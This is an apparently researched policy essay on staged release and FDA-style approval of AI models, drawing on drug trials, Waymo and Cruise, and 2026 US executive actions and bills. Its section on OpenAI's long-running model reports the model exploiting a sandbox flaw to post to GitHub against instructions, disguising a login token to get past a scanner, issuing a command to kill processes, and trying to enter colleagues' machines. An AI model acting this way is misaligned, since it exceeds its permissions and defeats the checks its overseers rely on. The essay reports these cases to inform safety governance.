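| Step | What the developer limits | What should stop the advance |
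|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | No real users, and only practice tasks in a sandbox | Dangerous abilities without matching safeguards, or harmful acts during the tests |
| Silent running | The system sees real cases, but nobody acts on its output | Too many errors when experts check its answers against those of the people doing the job |
| Use by staff | A small group, few permissions, and runs short enough to review | Any serious act outside the instructions |
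| Selected partners | Named organisations, agreed uses and a fixed period | Misuse, or a kind of harm that staff never met |
| The public | How much each person can use, and which actions need approval | A rise in reported harm, which should lead the developer to restore an earlier version |

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, if a model's remaining risk is higher than OpenAI accepts, the company does not release it until extra safeguards have lowered the risk. OpenAI treats the results of one round of ability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting the risk. But it decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold by "holistic judgment", which leaves more room for argument than a drug trial's written stopping rules.

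### Running silently beside people

In silent running, a system gets the same information as the people doing a job and records what it would have done. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the second of four phases for hospital AI. In the paper's example, software would check routine scans for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, and suggest treatment while doctors carried on as usual. The hospital would count how often the software disagreed with the doctors, how often its safety checks stopped it, and whether it had the data it needed. Before moving to the next phase, the hospital would have to meet criteria set in advance and have a way to go back. The paper describes a design and has no results yet.

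Suppose the software and the doctors disagree about 100 of 2,000 scans, and a panel of specialists finds the software wrong in 60 of those cases. The software's error rate is then at least 3%. It may be higher, because the panel never sees the scans that both the software and the doctors misread.

Silent running suits single judgements, such as reading a scan. It is less useful for an agent, whose second step depends on the result of its first, because a silent agent never carries out the first step. Driving software that runs silently while a person drives has the same problem. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, nobody learns how the car behind would have reacted. Failures that develop over many actions can therefore stay hidden until people use the agent for real work.

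### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when the company began using the model internally, with monitoring and limited access.

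Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying. In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's rules asked for entries on the public code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then using it to post its entry.

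In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them from the scoring system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome.

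OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured this behaviour, probably partly because they were too short. The escape to GitHub took an hour, so a 30-minute test would have missed it. The fialuridine pilot study was also too short to reveal the drug's harm.

OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained them to do better. A new monitor evaluates a run as a whole instead of each action separately, and can pause the run until the user has checked it. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

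Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but that rating counts luck and barriers that happened to hold in the model's favor. One missed command, to end every process the model had permission to stop, did no damage only because it timed out. In another case, the model logged in to other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees.

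OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it did not say how many runs that covered. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 100, and 30,000 clean runs with a rate as high as 1 in 10,000. The statement also covered only this model's renewed use inside the company. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own hacking tests on the same day it published the statement.

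The episode is still good evidence for staged release, because a small group found a serious flaw that the tests had missed. The barrier was less successful, because other contestants saw the new technique before OpenAI closed the GitHub post, which it did quickly. Six later record entries cite the technique, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked training trick did no harm, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back a leaked password.

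### Holding a model back

OpenAI had tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared people would use it for fake news and spam. In February it published a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was gradually increasing the model's strength rather than the number of users.

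In August 2019 two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, which shows how little control one company has over the pace of release. We can't tell from the absence of misuse whether the delay was necessary. The model may never have been dangerous, or the people who might have misused it may have had easier methods.

In April 2026 Anthropic instead gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than earlier ones, only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The limited release meant Anthropic's partners could repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. A phase two drug trial offers no such protection, because it teaches researchers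 about a drug without making the public more resistant to its side effects.

The time such a restriction gives defenders depends on how soon other developers catch up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear. If other developers follow the trend, defenders gain roughly seven months at most.

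### From simulation to an empty driver's seat

Driverless cars have gone through similar steps on public roads, and there is far more data on them than on AI agents. Developers start with simulation. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

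Next the car drives on public roads with a trained person at the wheel, ready to take over. This safety driver is a barrier, but each time the driver takes over, engineers have to work out what the car would have done next. The developer removes the driver only after this stage, at first in a limited area. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small service in Austin in 2024.

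### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. If *F* is the chance that a car causes a death in any one mile, the calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of miles, *n*, that the cars must drive without a death:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*)

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

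That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, the same standard would require about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, for an 80% chance of showing it. The same comparison for injuries would take only 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

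Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone. They recommended simulation and other methods, followed by pilot studies under rules that regulators would revise as evidence arrived. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until large numbers of them are on the road. A fleet of 10,000 would drive the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But if those cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people in that time. The fleet has to start small enough for someone to notice such a problem early.

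Waiting for proof also does harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study that found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is sound if the cars are slightly safer, but it might take 11 billion miles of driving to establish that.

### What Waymo's miles show

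By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Based on the company's figures, human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 3, or 95% fewer. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are about 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for Waymo's cars, or 82% fewer.

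The company made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data. The injury figure for human drivers is adjusted upward to include the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers looked at about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 they considered.

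Waymo's 271 million miles don't pass Kalra and Paddock's test of 275 million miles without a death, because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The company says it has too few miles to compare fatality rates.

The total also combines many versions of the software, so it shows that the programme as a whole has been safer than human driving, but not that the latest version is. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than people. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could drive that far in weeks, but only after the new version was carrying passengers.

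### Failures that crash rates miss

Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, where it had driven too few miles to judge, but some of its recent problems arose there. In June 2026 it recalled thousands of cars after some had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

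In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. As with the C-141's wing, good results in one range of conditions did not reliably predict results in the next.

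A software recall can reach every car without a visit to a garage, but the repair may not work. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company said it had fully installed a fix by 17 November 2025. Almost a year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo's stated completion date. Waymo's recall filing had reported no collisions, so a regulator who tracked only crashes, and not dangerous behaviour that had yet to hurt anyone, would have missed the problem.

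### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, expanded quickly in San Francisco. In August 2023 California regulators allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

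Cruise's staff did not tell state officials about the dragging when they met the next day, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

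Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar failure with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Five million miles of driving would therefore have had only a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the flaw. A simulation could have found it if someone had asked what the car would do with a person trapped underneath.

Outsiders also had no good way to compare Cruise with its rivals. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a rate because companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive. Whoever decides whether a system can move to the next step needs good information, and here the regulators lacked the mileage and, at first, the facts of the crash.

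### What an AI system has instead of a dose

A doctor can measure exactly how much of a drug each volunteer receives. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are the number of users, the length of each run and the agent's permissions, but nobody can combine these into one figure. Ten people whose agent can transfer money may create more risk than ten thousand whose agent can only read files. A developer who relaxes one limit at a time still has a better chance of finding which change caused a new failure.

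The increases also tend to be much larger than in medicine. Suppose an agent does serious harm once in 100,000 runs. If 200 employees each start ten runs a day for 30 days, there is about a 45% chance that they see the harm at least once. If the public then starts 100 million runs on the first day, about 1,000 of them will do serious harm. A drug firm has to manufacture and ship each dose, but an AI developer can copy software to more computers almost at once. Developers therefore have to choose to add a wait like the one that protects volunteers in sentinel dosing.

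A drug's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, but AI systems change often. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new version of a language model can change how a product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same. A product that passed its tests may then fail after a model update. The new solvent in Massengill's elixir shows how much one change can matter.

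Repeating every stage after every update would make it almost impossible to release updates, including those that fix dangerous flaws. Xu and colleagues suggest treating any change to a model, its instructions or its reference material as a new version, then checking which other parts depend on what changed. This limits retesting, but it relies on engineers knowing what a change can affect, which they often don't with language models.

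Withdrawal is easier for some AI systems than for any drug. FDA inspectors never recovered all of Massengill's elixir, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user within minutes. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recover any of the copies. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study the model and find flaws its developer missed, but nobody can reverse it, so it calls for stronger evidence than the steps before it.

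An untested drug harms nobody while it sits in a laboratory freezer, but an AI agent can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and in August it paused some of its training. Yet its governance framework covers internal use only for the risk that a model will get around human oversight, and only in some cases. A gate at public release comes too late for these dangers. The first gate has to come before an agent can run code on a machine with a possible route to the internet, which may be during training.

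## Whether AI needs an approval authority like the one for drugs

AI developers mostly set their own release steps and decide whether they have enough evidence to take the next one. A drug firm, however, needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new medicine. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was studying a process that would release new AI models only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Four weeks later Trump signed an order that made government testing voluntary.

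### Tests joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the drug system as "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Many other rules include only one of these two parts. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, made developers report some test results but gave no official the power to stop a release because of them.

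The regulator's power to veto a drug improves the tests. Officials base their decision on the firm's trials and need results they can trust, so they check how the trials were run and can insist on better ones. They usually want stronger evidence than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Drug firms also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they earn most from their newest products and will need approval for the next one.

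Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make an approval system workable. The regulator must be able to identify the product, identify the firms, measure the risks, see whether firms are testing, and see whether they are developing something new. The industry must also have few enough firms for the regulator to keep track of them. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether the benefits of such a system outweigh its drawbacks, even for drugs.

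### How far frontier AI meets the conditions

In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell thought that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, might not yet meet the conditions for drug-style approval. They expected that better tests and experience with lighter rules could help.

The conditions about firms are now fairly well met. In 2024 it was unclear whether a few rich companies would keep dominating the field or whether cheaper methods would let in many small ones. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions counts five major American developers and says all five have agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. One office could keep track of five companies, but it would struggle with the far larger number of businesses that build products on these models, some of which change the safeguards or add new tools.

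An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, because further training, new tools or a reworded instruction can change what it does, as AISI found with Astra. A regulator who approved Astra would have to specify its instructions, tools and safeguards, and decide which changes needed a new approval. Such changes also make evidence harder to combine. Doctors can pool reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug, but reports about twenty altered versions of a model may describe twenty different risks.

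Carpenter and Ezell consider the measurement of risk perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug reviewers know where to look for most harms. For instance, they have established ways to measure liver damage and can count the cases in a trial. Some of the harms people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can say how likely they are. Testers have to invent scenarios, much as bank regulators do in stress tests, and they can miss harms they don't think of. The stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

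Since 2024 developers have become better at measuring everyday misconduct. OpenAI's simulation of coding work covered far more tasks than a normal phase three trial has patients. But severe harm has become harder to test for. Carpenter and Ezell mentioned that models might behave well in tests and differently in use, and recent models such as Astra often show signs of recognising a test, which a drug cannot do.

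A regulator would also have trouble seeing AI tests. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics committees and an application to the FDA, so a firm can hardly run one in secret, but an AI company tests models on its own computers. OpenAI was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own hacking test, and a regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the connection no sooner. Inspectors inside the companies could help. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But even the FDA finds it hard to enforce testing after approval. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

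A leading model is difficult to develop in secret because training one takes a huge data centre. But altering an existing model takes much less computing power, and an American regulator can't inspect a laboratory in China. AI can also do harm before release. Carpenter and Ezell asked in 2024 whether a regulator should have to approve large training runs as well as releases. That question became practical in 2026, when agents attacked real companies during training and testing.

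### What a gate makes firms find out

The most useful lesson in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is that requiring approval before sale produces knowledge as well as safety. Massengill could sell its elixir in 1937 without finding out whether the solvent was poisonous. A firm that needs evidence to sell a drug has to pay for the research, and over the decades this research has taught the public a great deal about how drugs work. AI developers have commercial reasons to disclose little, so an approval requirement might add even more to public knowledge of AI. The report, from a research group often critical of the technology industry, doesn't say whether AI needs its own agency.

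Driverless cars offer an example. A regulator could have made Cruise's mileage, the figure IIHS lacked, a condition of the company's next permit.

According to the AI Now Institute, a regulator has the most influence just before a product goes on sale, when the firm most wants permission. Afterwards, officials must rely on recalls and fines, and large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary expense. Doctors and insurers provide a second check on drugs, since they can refuse to prescribe or pay for one they doubt, but AI has few equivalent checks. The institute also wants developers to show that their products work, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit.

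The institute thinks drug-style approval suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. A hospital can compare software that reads bone scans with the judgement of specialists, but nobody can list everything people might do with a general model. For those models, the institute suggests learning from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. Approving each application is sensible for medical software or hiring tools. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any product, so approval at that stage would have come too late.

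### Delay, general use and fast releases

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics quoted by the AI Now Institute, call licensing and an "FDA for algorithms" a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". RANE (2026), a risk advisory firm, warned in June that American limits on releasing and exporting models could let Chinese competitors win.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a month's wait costs $1 billion, a disaster would cost $50 billion, and the tests done in that month would catch 40% of the models that would cause one. The wait is worthwhile if the model has more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the tests catch only 10%, the chance has to be above 20%. Critics who doubt the tests can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose the delay. Supporters can reply that a wait also gives defenders time to repair their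 software, as the restricted release of Mythos Preview did.

Competition between countries does not always weaken rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation and later became stricter. This is only modestly reassuring for AI, because China and the United States see it as a source of military power and have more reason to race.

General-purpose AI models are also harder to review than drugs. Reviewers can weigh a drug's benefits and risks for patients with one disease, but a model that helps a company find flaws in its software can help a thief find them too. A regulator could test for a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and leave ordinary uses to existing agencies such as the FDA, which already reviews medical devices that use AI. This would make the job manageable, but it would miss harms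 that nobody has thought of.

An approval authority would also have to keep up with fast releases. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a six-month review of GPT-5.6 would have ended after Astra came out. Reviews can be shorter, like the FDA's 30-day check before a first human trial, but a short review allows only short tests, such as Apollo's three days with Astra.

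Some critics worry most about political power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right to challenge them in court would reduce that danger. These safeguards wouldn't stop strict rules from making it harder to compete with established firms, a problem the AI Now Institute acknowledges in drug regulation.

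### What the White House did

By early May 2026, the government's testers at CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). But CAISI had no legal power to delay or block a model, or to publish what it found.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but called it off that day. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as saying it "could have been a blocker". He signed a revised order on 2 June. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, publicly rejected the idea that it could turn into an "FDA for AI", according to the conservative site NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

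The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) supports Sacks. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Its test covers hacking ability, but not biological weapons or whether an agent obeys its instructions.

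Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps made the programme voluntary in name only.

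This arguably wasn't licensing, because the order created no legal duty and OpenAI could have refused. According to Just Security, a compulsory permit system would need a statute to authorize it. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so refusing would have been risky. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Neither CAISI's testing nor the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic met Carpenter and Ezell's definition. CAISI could test models but not block them, and the department blocked Anthropic's models without a published test that the company could have passed beforehand. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the department's action "a standardless export letter". A drug firm that fears rejection can run a better trial, but a developer that fears an unexplained ban has more reason to please officials than to improve its tests.

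In August officials completed the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a company would limit employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who used it. That would reduce the danger from internal use, which most release rules ignore. The framework excludes open models, even though developers cannot recall their weights after publishing them.

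*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the framework was still secret. There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking skill, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train for it. But secrecy also removes much of the benefit that the AI Now Institute sees in an approval requirement. Tech Policy Press argues that a model has not passed a safety review if intelligence agencies understand it but the public doesn't.

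### The bills in Congress

A lasting approval system would need a law. On 23 July, members of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

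In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

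| | New drug | June 2026 order | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Compulsory | Voluntary | Periodic assessments by outside evaluators |
| Who can block a release | The FDA | Nobody, under the order itself | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Who has to prove what | The firm must show that the drug is safe and works | Nobody has to prove anything | The government must show an imminent risk of catastrophe |
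| If nobody acts | The drug stays off the market | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains why safety advocates objected to the bill. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, yet the department could never set standards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also complained that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The requirement to show an imminent catastrophe partly answers that complaint, since the court would have to consider that danger.

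Hashim also found improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic had reason to want a court involved after the export controls in June, and that protection could help any developer under a hostile administration. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

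The same test results can lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether someone must prove a model dangerous to block it or prove it safe to approve it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a weak test flags 20 of them along with 95 of the 950 safe ones. About 17% of the flagged models are dangerous, as are about 3% of those that pass. A court that blocks a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous would block none of them, while a regulator that accepts a risk of at most 1% would approve none.

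If a better test flagged 48 of the dangerous models and only 19 of the safe ones, about 72% of the flagged models would be dangerous, compared with 0.2% of the rest. The court and the regulator would then both block every flagged model and allow the others. Better tests would therefore settle much of the dispute between supporters of the two systems.

Drug regulation also began before good tests existed, and trial methods and legal powers then developed together over decades. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could likewise start with reporting rules for AI and learn from them. They recognize the risk that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review. This power could limit the damage from a known danger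 while testers learn to find others.
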